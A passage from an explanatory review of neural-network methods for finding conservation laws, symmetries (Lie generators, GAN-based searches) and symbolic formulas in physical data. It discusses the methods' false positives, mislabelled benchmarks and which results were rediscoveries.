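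H = ½(p² + q²) + ½(x² + y²) + x²y − εy³,

where ε is a fixed number. At ε = −1/3 the system is integrable, and it conserves a second quantity,

D = pq + xy + xy² + x³/3.

For other values of ε, D changes at the rate (1 + 3ε)y²p. If ε = −0.3 and all four numbers in the state are around 0.1, D is about 0.02 and changes by about 0.0001 per unit of time. The sign of p also alternates, so much of the change cancels. A network trained on such states could learn D with a very low loss, although the energy is the only quantity the system conserves everywhere.

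Approximate laws can be useful if researchers know that they are approximate. Liu and Tegmark simulated a close pair of stars orbiting a more distant third star, and their method at first counted the pair's own energy and angular momentum as two extra conserved quantities, although tides from the third star eventually change both. In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, three bodies with masses in the ratio 400:20:1 gave five conserved quantities, compared with four for equal masses. Liu and colleagues suggest that two of the five come from the heaviest body, which nearly conserves its own momentum, and three from the middle body, which orbits it like a planet. They call the result arguably a feature of the method. But the count doesn't show which quantities are exactly conserved, and someone without their knowledge of mechanics could mistake all five for exact laws.

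### An attempt to filter out false laws

The full title of *From Data to Laws*, from March 2026, ends with the words "Without False Positives". The paper describes a program that trains a network on recorded trajectories to minimise

loss = (average variance within a trajectory) / (variance of the trajectory averages + 0.0001).

The denominator discourages constant outputs. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero, but it also gives a constant function a loss of exactly zero, so later tests have to detect constant functions. The program trains the network from ten random starts, keeps the most constant result and searches for a formula. It tries weighted sums of products of up to four variables, sums that include logarithms for a predator–prey model, and general symbolic regression.

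A formula must then pass two tests on held-out trajectories:

- Its standard deviation along a trajectory, divided by the size of its average there, must be below 0.01 on average.
- Its averages on different trajectories must have a standard deviation at least ten times its typical fluctuation within a trajectory.

The first test is weak by itself, because adding a large constant to a formula makes its relative fluctuation small. For example, the position x of a weight swinging between −1 and 1 isn't conserved, but x + 1000 easily passes the first test. The second test doesn't have this weakness.

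The benchmark has nine simulated systems, each with 500 or 1,000 trajectories of 500 steps. The program accepted formulas for all four systems that the paper lists as having a law: a weight on a spring, two coupled springs, the predator–prey model and the Hénon–Heiles system. It accepted none for the five listed as having no law. One of these is the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection. When the researcher switched off the second test, the program accepted a formula for the Lorenz system that had nearly the same value on every trajectory.

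However, four of the five "no law" labels are wrong. The simulated double pendulum has no friction, so it conserves energy, and *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* gives the formula for that energy. A light body moving near the Earth and Moon conserves the Jacobi integral in coordinates that rotate with them. The other two systems are the Burgers and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations, which describe waves on a periodic domain and conserve the wave's average height. *From Data to Laws* acknowledges this law for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation but calls it trivial. Every simulated wave starts with an average of zero, so the average doesn't differ between trajectories and the second test has to reject it. Finding no law in these four systems was therefore a miss, and only the Lorenz system tests whether the program avoids false positives.

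Some of the accepted formulas are doubtful too. For the coupled springs, *From Data to Laws* reports a logarithmic function of the sum of the two momenta, with a relative fluctuation of 0.00001. The outer springs are fixed to walls, and the equations in the paper give

(p₁ + p₂)' = −k₁q₁ − k₃q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the displacements and k₁ and k₃ the stiffnesses of the outer springs. This isn't zero in general, so the sum isn't conserved, and neither is its logarithm. The accepted formula is a false positive.

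For the single spring, the stiffness and mass differ between trajectories, but the network receives only position and momentum. The trajectories are ellipses of different shapes, and many of them cross. A function that is constant along each ellipse must have the same value on any two that cross, so no function of position and momentum alone can be a useful law for all the trajectories. The energy formula works only because it also contains the stiffness and mass.

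The paper also gives a bound on false positives. The bound assumes that a false law fluctuates by at least some fixed amount within each trajectory, which excludes slow drift. It also treats a false law as a random function unrelated to the dynamics, although the program selects the most constant function it can find.

The spring with c = 0.001, which loses 0.6 per cent of x² + p² per cycle, shows why the first assumption matters. In recordings of one cycle, the relative standard deviation of x² + p² is about 0.002, which passes the first test. If the starting amplitudes range from 1 to 2, x² + p² ranges from 1 to 4 between trajectories. That spread is hundreds of times larger than the fluctuation within each trajectory, so x² + p² also passes the second test, even though it isn't conserved.

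### Enlarging the region

*From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, from October 2026, starts with a small region, estimates how many independent quantities it allows, and repeats the search on larger and larger regions. The researchers use neural deflation, which trains networks one at a time and penalises any that repeat earlier ones. For each region, they train new networks on 50,000 random states and validate them on another 50,000.

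They first tested the point that moves away from the origin, using squares centred on (2, 0). The loss was small everywhere when the square extended 1.5 or 1.9 in each direction. At 2.1 the square contained the origin, and a patch of high loss appeared there. For the frictionless oscillator, the loss stayed small in squares of the same sizes, because x² + p² is smooth at the origin. The method can therefore distinguish a law that breaks down at a resting state from one that does not.

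The Hénon–Heiles system was harder. The researchers enlarged a four-dimensional box around a moving state, and in a separate experiment a region around the resting state that contained all motions up to a given energy. In the boxes, they found three quantities until the box reached the resting state, as the flow-box theorem would suggest, and then lost the third. The fate of the second depended on ε:

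| ε | Quantities conserved everywhere | Second quantity in growing boxes | Second quantity in growing energy regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 2 | Survives | Survives |
| −0.3 | 1 | Survives | Survives |
| −0.2 | 1 | Survives | Breaks down as the region grows |
| −0.1 | 1 | Breaks down as the box grows | Missing even from the smallest region |
| 0 | 1 | Breaks down as the box grows | Missing even from the smallest region |

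The results for ε = −0.3 look like those of an integrable system because the rate of change of D is proportional to 1 + 3ε. The loss depends on the square of that rate, so the factor from ε is 100 times smaller at ε = −0.3 than at ε = 0. The researchers conclude that their method isn't a sharp detector of integrability. A quantity that appears conserved in every region they tried could still turn out not to be conserved in a larger one.

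For the double pendulum, the number of conserved quantities found fell gradually from three to one as the box grew. The third failed before the box reached the resting state, possibly because the same trajectory passed through the box several times. The second began to fail at about the size where the box first included states with enough energy to bring the lower arm upright. The researchers expected the high-loss areas to match the areas of chaotic motion, but found no consistent match, and the high-loss areas changed between training runs.

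The double pendulum conserves energy exactly, but even the loss for the energy rose as the box grew, because a larger region is harder for a network to fit. The researchers therefore judged the other quantities by comparing their losses with that of the energy. This comparison would not be possible in a system with no known conservation law.

### Checks before accepting a law

The easiest check is to test the law on new trajectories, which should be longer than the training trajectories and start in different places. A random split of one set of recordings, as in *From Data to Laws*, gives test trajectories of the same length from the same region. For the spring with c = 0.001, such a test on one-cycle recordings would miss the drift in x² + p², which falls by 47 per cent over 100 cycles.

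If a network fails outside its training region, the law may hold only locally, or the network may have extrapolated badly. Retraining on the larger region helps to tell which, especially if several random starts give the same result. For the energy regions of the double pendulum, the researchers kept the best of five runs at each size to reduce the influence of failed training.

Comparing how much a quantity varies between trajectories with how much it varies within them detects trivial constants, but only if the recordings include different values of the conserved quantity. For the simulated waves, new recordings with different average heights would have solved the problem.

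If the equations of motion are known, substituting them into the time derivative of a proposed formula shows exactly whether it is conserved. In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, Liu and colleagues list arctan(p/x) + ln(√(x² + p²))/c as the conserved quantity of the damped oscillator. At x = 1, p = 0, the first term changes at the rate −1 and the second doesn't change, so this quantity is not conserved. They had derived it by hand from an approximate solution that rotates in the wrong direction. The error didn't affect their networks, which used the equations themselves.

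A formula can pass the substitution test in part of a region without being a conservation law for the whole region. The ratio y/x passes this test for the outward-moving point wherever x isn't zero, and C passes it for the damped oscillator on any patch that doesn't surround the origin. To be a law for the whole region, a formula must also have a single value at each state there and vary continuously.

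## How can a network find the symmetries of data or of an equation?

To search for a symmetry rather than a conserved quantity, a researcher must first specify what the transformation should leave unchanged. This may be a function, a data distribution or a system's equations. Papers on symmetry discovery often don't distinguish between these cases, although the symmetries can differ.

A function, the data sampled from it and an equation can have different symmetries. The function f = x² + y² doesn't change under rotation, but if we record its value only at points with x > 0, the distribution of points lacks that symmetry, because a half turn moves every point to where there are no data. Conversely, a round cloud of points looks the same after any rotation, even if the quantity measured at each point depends only on x. Equations can also have symmetries that neither a function nor the data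 share. Doubling x and p is a symmetry of the frictionless oscillator's equations, but it multiplies x² + p² by four, and it would move recordings with amplitudes between 1 and 2 to amplitudes between 2 and 4.

### Extracting generators from a function

Suppose nobody knew the symmetry of f. We could write down a trial generator, a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and look for values of the four entries that leave f unchanged. A tiny step ε moves the point (x, y) to

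(x + ε(ax + by), y + ε(cx + dy)).

The gradient of f is (2x, 2y), so to first order the step changes f by

2x·ε(ax + by) + 2y·ε(cx + dy) = 2ε[ax² + (b + c)xy + dy²].

This must be zero at every point. The point (1, 0) gives a = 0, the point (0, 1) gives d = 0, and (1, 1) then gives c = −b. The remaining matrices have rows (0, b) and (−b, 0), so they are multiples of the generator of rotations.

*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) applies the same calculation to a trained network. This requires no formula for the function, because the software used for training can also compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its inputs. Each data point gives one linear equation for the entries of the unknown matrix, and the equations together form a table with one row per point.

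A trained network is never exactly symmetric, so the equations usually have no exact solution apart from zero. The researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds a set of independent trial matrices and gives each a singular value that measures how strongly it changes the output over the whole data set. For f and the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the singular values are 4.47, 4, 2 and 0. The largest belongs to uniform scaling and the zero belongs to rotation. When a network replaces f, the zero becomes a small number, so the researchers estimate the number of generators by counting the singular values close to zero.

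Gaps in the data can also produce near-zero singular values. If every point lay on the x axis, the equations would require only a = 0. Three singular values would then be zero, although f has only one generator of this kind.

Moskalev and colleagues measure separately how invariant a network is and how close its symmetry is to the true one. For example, a network that had learned x² + 1.02y² would be perfectly invariant under the generator with rows (0, 1.02) and (−1, 0). That generator moves points around ellipses, so it isn't quite a rotation.

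In one test, the researchers trained an ordinary network on a function of two five-dimensional vectors that doesn't change when both vectors rotate together. LieGG recovered the rotation generators accurately even when the training set was small, and more training data made the network more invariant. The researchers also trained a two-layer network and a six-layer network to classify handwritten digits turned at various angles. LieGG found approximately the rotation generator in both, though the two-layer network's version included some scaling and shearing. Neither network was fully invariant. For the images, the researchers considered only linear maps of the plane, which left four unknown numbers. The networks' training determined those numbers, but the method could not have found any other kind of map.

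More accurate networks tended to be more invariant, but the correlation between accuracy and the measure of broken invariance was moderate (−0.49). Some networks with equal accuracy had learned the symmetry to different degrees.

### Searching with two competing networks

LieGG finds symmetries of the function a network computes. *SymmetryGAN* (Desai, Nachman and Thaler, 2021) looks for symmetries of a data distribution instead, using adversarial training, a method from image generation. One network, the proposer, transforms the data. It is usually called the "generator", but it isn't the generator of a symmetry. Another network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a point is an original rather than a transformed one. If the proposer has found a symmetry, the transformed data have the same distribution as the originals, so no discriminator can do better than guessing.

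Desai and colleagues point out that preserving the distribution is too weak a requirement. For example, swapping the shortest height with the tallest, the 10th percentile with the 90th, and so on leaves the distribution of people's heights unchanged, and a similar swap exists for any single continuous variable. They therefore require a symmetry to preserve a reference distribution too. They usually choose the uniform distribution, so the transformation must preserve lengths, areas or volumes. The percentile swap generally fails this requirement because it stretches some intervals and shrinks others. They searched only among linear maps and shifts, because mathematicians have no convenient description of all area-preserving maps.

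If g is the proposed transformation and d the discriminator's output, the loss is

L = −average of [log d(x) + log(1 − d(g(x)))].

Training adjusts d to make L small and g to make it large. When the discriminator can do no better than guess, d is ½ everywhere and L equals 2 log 2, about 1.39. This is the highest value the proposer can reach against the best discriminator, so a lower loss after training shows that g isn't a symmetry. One experiment used a bell curve centred on 0.5, whose only symmetries of the form b + cx are x and 1 − x. With b fixed at 1 and a positive starting value for c, training stopped at 1 + 0.5x, which isn't a symmetry, and the loss was below 2 log 2.

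The identity transformation, which maps x to x, reaches the maximum for every data set, so a proposer can collapse to it without learning anything. For the bell curve, this happened whenever c started positive and b was free. Desai and colleagues argue that a collapse to exactly the identity has probability zero when the symmetries form a continuous family, because training then stops at the member nearest to its random start.

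They also applied the method to simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider that each produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. They described each collision with four numbers, the two components of each jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam. The proposer could turn the two jets by different angles, but training always led to equal angles. This is correct because the jets fly off in nearly opposite directions, so a symmetry has to turn them together. The researchers then allowed any rotation in four dimensions and measured how much each rotation disturbed the jets' even spread of directions, using a score that is zero for identical distributions. Random rotations averaged 0.37 and 0.34 for the two jets, and the learned ones averaged 0.0058 and 0.0090. Sampling noise alone gave 0.0010, so the learned rotations were close to symmetries but not exact.

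Each run of SymmetryGAN gives one transformation rather than a whole family. Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, introduced LieGAN, which learns generators. The proposer contains a few matrices L₁, L₂, … and no deep network. For each data point it draws random weights w₁, w₂, … and applies the transformation

g = exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …),

where exp is the matrix exponential, the result of repeating an infinitesimal step many times. The loss is the same as SymmetryGAN's apart from its sign, but each example is now an input together with its correct output.

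Setting all the matrices to zero would give the identity, so Yang and colleagues penalise similarity between the data before and after the transformation. Another penalty keeps the matrices from becoming copies of each other.

LieGAN's discriminator receives inputs and outputs together, so the method mixes the symmetry of the function with that of the data distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that if the data are spread evenly over all directions, a correct rotation symmetry can produce data that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the original. If values of x² + y² are recorded only at x > 0, however, a discriminator could recognise many rotated points from their position alone. Yang and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that a partly correct set of generators has a lower loss than a wrong one.

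Yang and colleagues tested their method on two bodies orbiting each other, restricting the search to 2 × 2 matrices acting separately on each position and momentum. The learned generator matched the generator of rotations with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 would mean the two were the same up to scale. SymmetryGAN produced a matrix that looked the same, but it represented a single rotation by 90 degrees, whose matrix happens to equal the generator.

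### The Lorentz group

The hardest test of LieGAN involved special relativity. Observers moving at constant velocity relative to each other measure different energies E and momenta p for the same particle, but agree on E² − p² in units where the speed of light is 1. The transformations between their measurements form the Lorentz group. Its continuous part has six generators, three for rotations in space and three for boosts, which are changes of velocity.

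Yang and colleagues used a standard data set of two million particle jets, where the task is to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter particles. The answer shouldn't depend on the observer's motion. They gave the proposer seven matrices, one more than necessary. After training, three resembled rotations, three resembled boosts, and the seventh scaled energy and momentum by roughly the same factor.

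They then computed which quadratic expression the learned matrices leave unchanged, and the result matched E² − p² with a cosine similarity of −0.9975. The similarity's negative sign doesn't matter, because a transformation that preserves E² − p² also preserves p² − E². A classifier that used the learned expression was 93.8 per cent accurate, compared with 94.0 per cent for one that used the exact expression and 93.4 per cent for a similar one without Lorentz symmetry. Because these accuracies are so close, they are much weaker evidence about the symmetry than the match with E² − p².

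Other researchers have found weaknesses in LieGAN. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that LieGAN learned the wrong range of rotations and also learned large sideways shifts when trained on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees either way. In *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations* (2024), LieGAN found the correct symmetry of a bell-shaped distribution when it had enough data, but took far longer than the method proposed there.

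### Symmetries that aren't linear

A matrix can rotate, stretch or shear data but can't bend it, so *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2023) adds two networks to LieGAN. An encoder turns the data into latent variables, a matrix transforms these, and a decoder turns the result back into data. Training combines the adversarial loss with a penalty for errors in reconstructing the original data. The user of this method, called LaLiGAN, must supply pairs of successive states and the number of latent variables.

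One test of LaLiGAN used a simulated chemical system with two concentrations, u and v, on a grid of 100 × 100 points. The system's equations have a simple rotation symmetry that mixes u and v at every point. But each snapshot had 10,000 numbers, enough for only one of the two concentrations, so the symmetry wasn't linear in the data. With two latent variables, LaLiGAN learned a matrix with rows (0.06, −3.07) and (3.05, −0.04), which is close to a multiple of the rotation generator.

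LaLiGAN also found rotations for a pendulum and a predator–prey system, after the latent variables were rescaled. For the pendulum, its error was 0.0040, compared with 0.0063 for LieGAN. However, both systems were bound to have a rotation, because their trajectories are closed loops nested around a resting state, as long as the pendulum doesn't swing over the top. A standard construction in mechanics turns such loops into circles, with each state moving around its circle at a constant rate. Turning all the circles by the same angle then maps solutions to solutions, so the rotation is a real symmetry, but one that every system with this kind of motion has.

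The encoder can also create a false symmetry. If it maps all the data onto the line where both latent variables are equal, the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1) sends every point to zero. The transformations generated by this matrix therefore leave the data unchanged, so the discriminator can't detect them. Yang and colleagues constrain the encoder's last layer to prevent this.

Even when LaLiGAN succeeds, the symmetry is hidden in the encoder and decoder. Hu, Li and Lin (2025), in *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, instead recover formulas with a program called LieNLSD. They consider equations such as Burgers' equation,

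u_t = u_xx + u_x²,

where u depends on position x and time t, and the subscripts stand for derivatives. One of its symmetries stretches x by 2 and t by 4, because all three terms then shrink to a quarter.

LieNLSD needs measurements of u on a grid and a list of functions that may appear in the generators, such as all products of up to two variables. It estimates the derivatives from differences between neighbouring measurements and trains a network to predict u_t from u and its derivatives in space. The weights of the listed functions satisfy linear equations whose coefficients come from the data and the network's gradient. Singular value decomposition then gives the number of generators and their formulas, as in LieGG.

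| Data | Generators found | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Top-quark jets | 7 | Six Lorentz generators and a scaling |
| Burgers' equation | 6 | Shifts in x, t and u, the scaling above, and two that mix x, t and u |
| Wave equation in a plane | 20 | Ten transform space and time, one rescales u, and nine add another solution to u |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger equation in a plane | 6 | Three shifts, a rotation in space, a rotation of the wave's phase, and a scaling |

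These counts depend on the list of functions. The sum of two solutions of the wave equation is also a solution, so the equation has infinitely many symmetries that add a solution to u. Exactly nine independent solutions are polynomials of degree two or less, which explains the nine in the table. Terms of degree three would have added seven more.

The count for the Schrödinger equation is too low. A solution also remains a solution when viewed from a frame moving at constant velocity, if its phase changes to match. The generator for motion along x contains only the terms t, xu and xv, where u and v are the real and imaginary parts of the wave. Hu and colleagues' list of terms up to second order includes all three, so the program should have found two more generators, one for each spatial direction.

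Scaling is a doubtful symmetry of the jets for a different reason. Doubling all energies and momenta also doubles a jet's mass, and mass is one of the main clues to whether a top quark produced it. The near-zero singular value shows that the trained network's output hardly changes under scaling near the sampled data, but this doesn't make scaling a symmetry of the physics.

### Searching without a fixed list

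Burgers' equation also has symmetries whose generators are not polynomials. If w = eᵘ, the equation becomes w_t = w_xx, so adding a small constant to a solution w gives another solution. In terms of u, the generator of this symmetry is e⁻ᵘ.

*LieDiscover* (Li, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) builds its list of expressions as it searches. For Burgers' equation, it starts with 1, t, x and u. A network proposes one new expression at a time, and the program checks whether the longer list allows more generators. Reinforcement learning trains the network by rewarding short expressions that increase the number of generators. The program also removes false solutions caused by limited data or by identities between listed expressions. On eight test equations, it recovered generators with higher powers, exponentials and trigonometric functions.

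LieDiscover still needs a list of candidate terms from the user, because it identifies the equation as a sum of such terms before searching for symmetries. If the true equation contains a term that isn't on the list, the search will use the wrong equation. If LieDiscover identifies the equation correctly, mathematicians can also look for its symmetries without a network, using Sophus Lie's classical method.

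All of these methods start from scratch on every new data set. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and AP, October 2026) trains one network on many functions so that it can be reused. The method takes sampled values of a function and returns the generators that leave the function unchanged. The network handles only the statistical part, estimating the function's coefficients in a standard set of wave-like functions. An exact calculation then finds the generators from these coefficients.

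The main test used functions of a direction in five-dimensional space, where rotations have ten generators. The user supplies this full group, and the method determines which of its generators leave each function unchanged. The researchers trained the network on 40,005 functions and tested it on 2,016 others, whose symmetries had between zero and ten generators. With few samples per function, the trained network gave the correct number of generators much more often than methods that analysed each function separately. For another group, the linear maps of the plane that preserve area and orientation, ordinary least squares was enough without a network.

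Karjol and colleagues also let the directions of symmetry vary from place to place. This makes it too easy to find symmetries of a single function, because at an ordinary point any function of n variables has n − 1 independent directions in which it doesn't change. They therefore use several functions measured at the same points and look for directions in which none of the functions changes.

### Finding coordinates that reveal a symmetry

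A change of coordinates can hide a simple symmetry. If we replace the oscillator's x and p with a = e^(x/2) − 1 and b = e^(p/2) − 1, its equations become

a' = (1 + a) ln(1 + b),  b' = −(1 + b) ln(1 + a),

and the rotation is no longer obvious. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, train a network to find coordinates in which it is obvious again. The user supplies the exact equations and chooses the symmetry to look for. The loss measures how badly the transformed equations violate that symmetry. For a shift along x, for example, it is based on the square of the derivative with respect to x, which should be zero. Only the change of coordinates is learned, by a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. If the loss falls below 0.001, a symbolic regression program looks for a formula for the new coordinates.

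Liu and Tegmark tested six systems. They had disguised three of them on purpose, including the oscillator. The most interesting is the geometry of space and time around a black hole that doesn't rotate. In the coordinates Karl Schwarzschild originally used, space around the black hole is curved. According to Liu and Tegmark, it took physicists 17 years to find coordinates in which space at any one moment is flat, so that shifts leave its geometry unchanged. The change affects only the time coordinate:

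t' = t + 2M[2u + ln((u − 1)/(u + 1))],  u = √(r/2M),

where M is the mass and r the distance from the centre. The network learned this function accurately. The shifts are symmetries of space at one moment, not of the whole black hole, whose gravity still depends on r.

The value of finding a hidden symmetry depends on what the user transforms. By the flow-box theorem, equations of motion always have a hidden shift symmetry in a small enough region around any state at which the system is moving. The geometry of spacetime need not have one, because changing coordinates can't remove its curvature.

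### From a trained network to a conservation law

Mototake (2020), in *Interpretable Conservation Law Estimation by Deriving the Symmetries of Dynamics*, uses symmetries to find conserved quantities. The data are positions and momenta at pairs of successive times. Mototake trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, to learn the surface on which the data lie, and then looks for transformations that keep points on this surface. If the data include every state the system can reach, these transformations are symmetries of both its energy and its equations of motion.

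Noether's theorem turns such a symmetry into a conserved quantity. Suppose the system is a planet, and the transformation is a small rotation that changes x by −y, y by x, pₓ by −p_y and p_y by pₓ, all multiplied by the same tiny angle. The conserved quantity G must satisfy

∂G/∂pₓ = −y,  ∂G/∂p_y = x,  ∂G/∂x = p_y,  ∂G/∂y = −pₓ.

The solution, up to a constant, is the angular momentum, G = xp_y − yp_x. Unlike networks that output a conserved quantity directly, this method also shows why the quantity is conserved.

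Mototake tested the method on motion at constant velocity, a body pulled towards a centre, and a simulated flock in a long-lasting pattern of motion. The first two have well-known conservation laws, and the result for the flock agreed with an earlier study. Data from such a flock may cover only one energy, and a transformation that preserves the data at that energy may not do so at others. Mototake therefore treats symmetries found this way as candidates.

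### The same symmetries with different generators

If a method finds several generators, their matrices depend partly on chance, so two correct training runs can give matrices that look unrelated. Any independent combinations of the generators describe the same symmetries, just as a single generator remains valid when multiplied by a nonzero number. For example, all shifts of a plane can be generated by steps along x and y, or by steps along the two diagonals.

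To compare results fairly, Hu and colleagues compute a distance from the angles between the spaces that two sets of generators span. The distance is zero if the spaces coincide. For the top-quark data, LieNLSD's distance from the expected generators was 0.092 and LieGAN's was 0.251.

To make the result easier to read, LieNLSD then selects the combinations with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to make many weights zero. *Discovering Sparse Representations of Lie Groups with Machine Learning* (2023) adds a similar term to the training loss. But which generators look simple depends on the coordinates. For example, the function x² + 4y² has a generator with rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0), which becomes an ordinary rotation if we measure y in units half as large.

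The number of generators doesn't depend on these choices, and neither does the way they combine. If A and B generate symmetries, then so does their commutator AB − BA, which measures how much the order of two small steps matters. The commutator must therefore be a combination of the generators already found, unless some are missing. *LieStoNet* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its training loss for systems with random motion. A set of generators can meet the requirement and still be incomplete. The six that LieNLSD found for the Schrödinger equation meet it, although two are missing.

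### How much was new?

Nearly all of these symmetries were known before the networks found them. Liu and Tegmark describe their results as rediscoveries, and the four random systems in *LieStoNet* have symmetries that the researchers had derived by hand. Researchers need known answers to measure a method's errors, but they also use them to design the method. For example, Yang and colleagues gave LieGAN seven matrices because they knew that the Lorentz group needs six.

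Known symmetries can still help with prediction. Hu and colleagues used the generators from LieNLSD to create extra training data for a network that solves equations. For the heat equation, the network's error fell from 0.107 to 0.060, the same as with the textbook symmetries. For Burgers' equation, it fell from 0.000233 to 0.000180, but results varied too much across the three training runs to be sure of the improvement.

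Desai and colleagues hoped to find symmetries of particle collisions that aren't immediately obvious. Their four-dimensional rotations passed the statistical test, but the researchers had no simple description of the whole set, so it is hard to tell whether the set contains any unfamiliar symmetries.

A language model can also look for symmetries in an equation rather than in data. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the physicist Alex Lupsasca describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro derived symmetries of waves around a rotating black hole. They include a change of scale that helps explain why tides don't deform black holes. The symmetries are described as new in the heading, but Lupsasca writes that the model "(re)derived" them.

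## Can what a network has learned be written as a formula?

A network trained to output a conserved quantity gives a number for each state, but people need a formula to prove that the quantity is conserved or to use it in a new calculation. The usual way to get one is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data well.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a fixed formula, such as y = wx + b, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. Most programs store a formula as an expression tree. The tree for x² + p² has a plus sign at the top and two multiplication signs below it. One multiplication sign branches to x and x, and the other to p and p, so the tree has seven nodes. Changing one node gives a different formula. For example, replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives x² − p².

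The number of possible trees grows at least exponentially with their size (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026, *ERBench*), so a program can try them all only if the formula is very short. The most common alternative is genetic programming, in which the program randomly changes a population of formulas, swaps branches between them and keeps the best. Miles Cranmer's PySR works this way, and researchers often compare other methods with it.

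A formula with enough constants can pass through every data point, so the search must reward shortness as well as accuracy. Many programs report the most accurate formula they found at each length and then choose the one at which the error drops most sharply. This can discard a small term that matters. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² + log x, which the search can reduce to x². At x = 100 the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, so slight noise hides it.

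### Why search inside a network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, explain with a simple count why a network can help. Suppose a result depends on 100 measurements through

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀)),

and that finding f or g alone would mean trying a billion formulas. A search on the raw data has to get both right at once, so it faces a billion times a billion combinations. But if researchers first train a network that has one part for f and another for g, they can fit a formula to each part separately, which takes only two billion attempts. Training the network is comparatively fast because gradients show how to adjust each weight, whereas no gradient leads from a plus sign to a multiplication sign.

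Cranmer and colleagues also ran a symbolic regression program directly on simulations of six bodies attracting each other. In the resulting formula, the second body's acceleration depended mainly on the positions of the first, fourth and sixth bodies. The formula fitted the data very poorly.

### Messages that turned out to be forces

Their own method starts with a graph network, which is designed for objects that interact in pairs. For each pair of particles, one part of the network takes the properties of both and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second part turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Training compares only the accelerations with the correct ones, so the messages can contain any numbers that help predict the accelerations.

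The researchers trained such networks on simulations of four or eight particles, in two and three dimensions, with known forces. In the standard version, each message had 100 numbers, and the most variable of these were almost unrelated to the forces (R² of at most 0.04). The researchers then tried a version with a bottleneck, which limited each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions. Another version kept all 100 numbers but added a penalty on their absolute size, which pushes unneeded numbers towards zero. For springs and two gravity-like forces, the messages in both restricted versions were almost exactly weighted sums of the true force components (R² of at least 0.977). For electric charges, this worked only with the bottleneck.

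A short argument explains why forces appear. The acceleration due to two neighbours is the sum of the accelerations due to each. Let φ be the part of the network that turns summed messages into an acceleration. If its predictions are right for any number of neighbours, then

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

for any two messages e₁ and e₂, so φ must be linear. If a message also has as many numbers as the force has components, φ can be reversed, and each message is a rotated or stretched copy of the force. With 100 numbers there is room for much else.

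The last step was to fit formulas to the number in the messages that varied most. The table shows some of the results for a force proportional to 1/r in a plane. In it, Δx and Δy are the components of the displacement between two particles, r is the distance between them, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force.

| Length | Formula | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.2 |
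| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

The formula of length 16 is the correct law, projected onto a slanted direction. The researchers' rule selects it because the logarithm of the error falls fastest there for each unit of added length. The rule works less well for the 1/r² force. Applied to the published errors, it narrowly selects −142m₂Δy/r³, although a longer formula that also includes Δx has an error about nine times smaller. Both formulas depend correctly on mass and distance, but the shorter one leaves out part of the direction.

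Symbolic regression recovered the force law in all eight types of simulation with the bottleneck, in six with the penalty and in none with the standard network. The designers had built in the assumptions that accelerations are a sum of contributions, one for each pair, and that the same function applies to every pair. They also supplied the masses and charges, and gave the symbolic regression program the precomputed distance r. The network learned from the data how the force depends on these quantities.

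### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known answer. In simulations of the universe, dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each of 215,854 halos is, using the properties of the halo and its neighbours. The trained network used only one of the 100 numbers in its messages, and symbolic regression turned the network into

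δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M),  e = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇),

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbour at distance r, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the masses of all neighbours within a fixed distance.

The two formulas are more alike than they look. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so the new formula counts a neighbour almost fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it, much like the old formula's cut-off. Some of the improvement may come from the new formula having seven fitted constants instead of three, and from the researchers having chosen the old cut-off distance by hand.

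Their test on unfamiliar data is stronger evidence for the value of short formulas. The researchers repeated the procedure without the densest 20 per cent of halos and obtained the same form of equation. On the omitted halos, the network's error rose from 0.063 in training to 0.142, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept another three years for testing. They withheld the masses and gave each body one adjustable number, which the network learned along with its weights.

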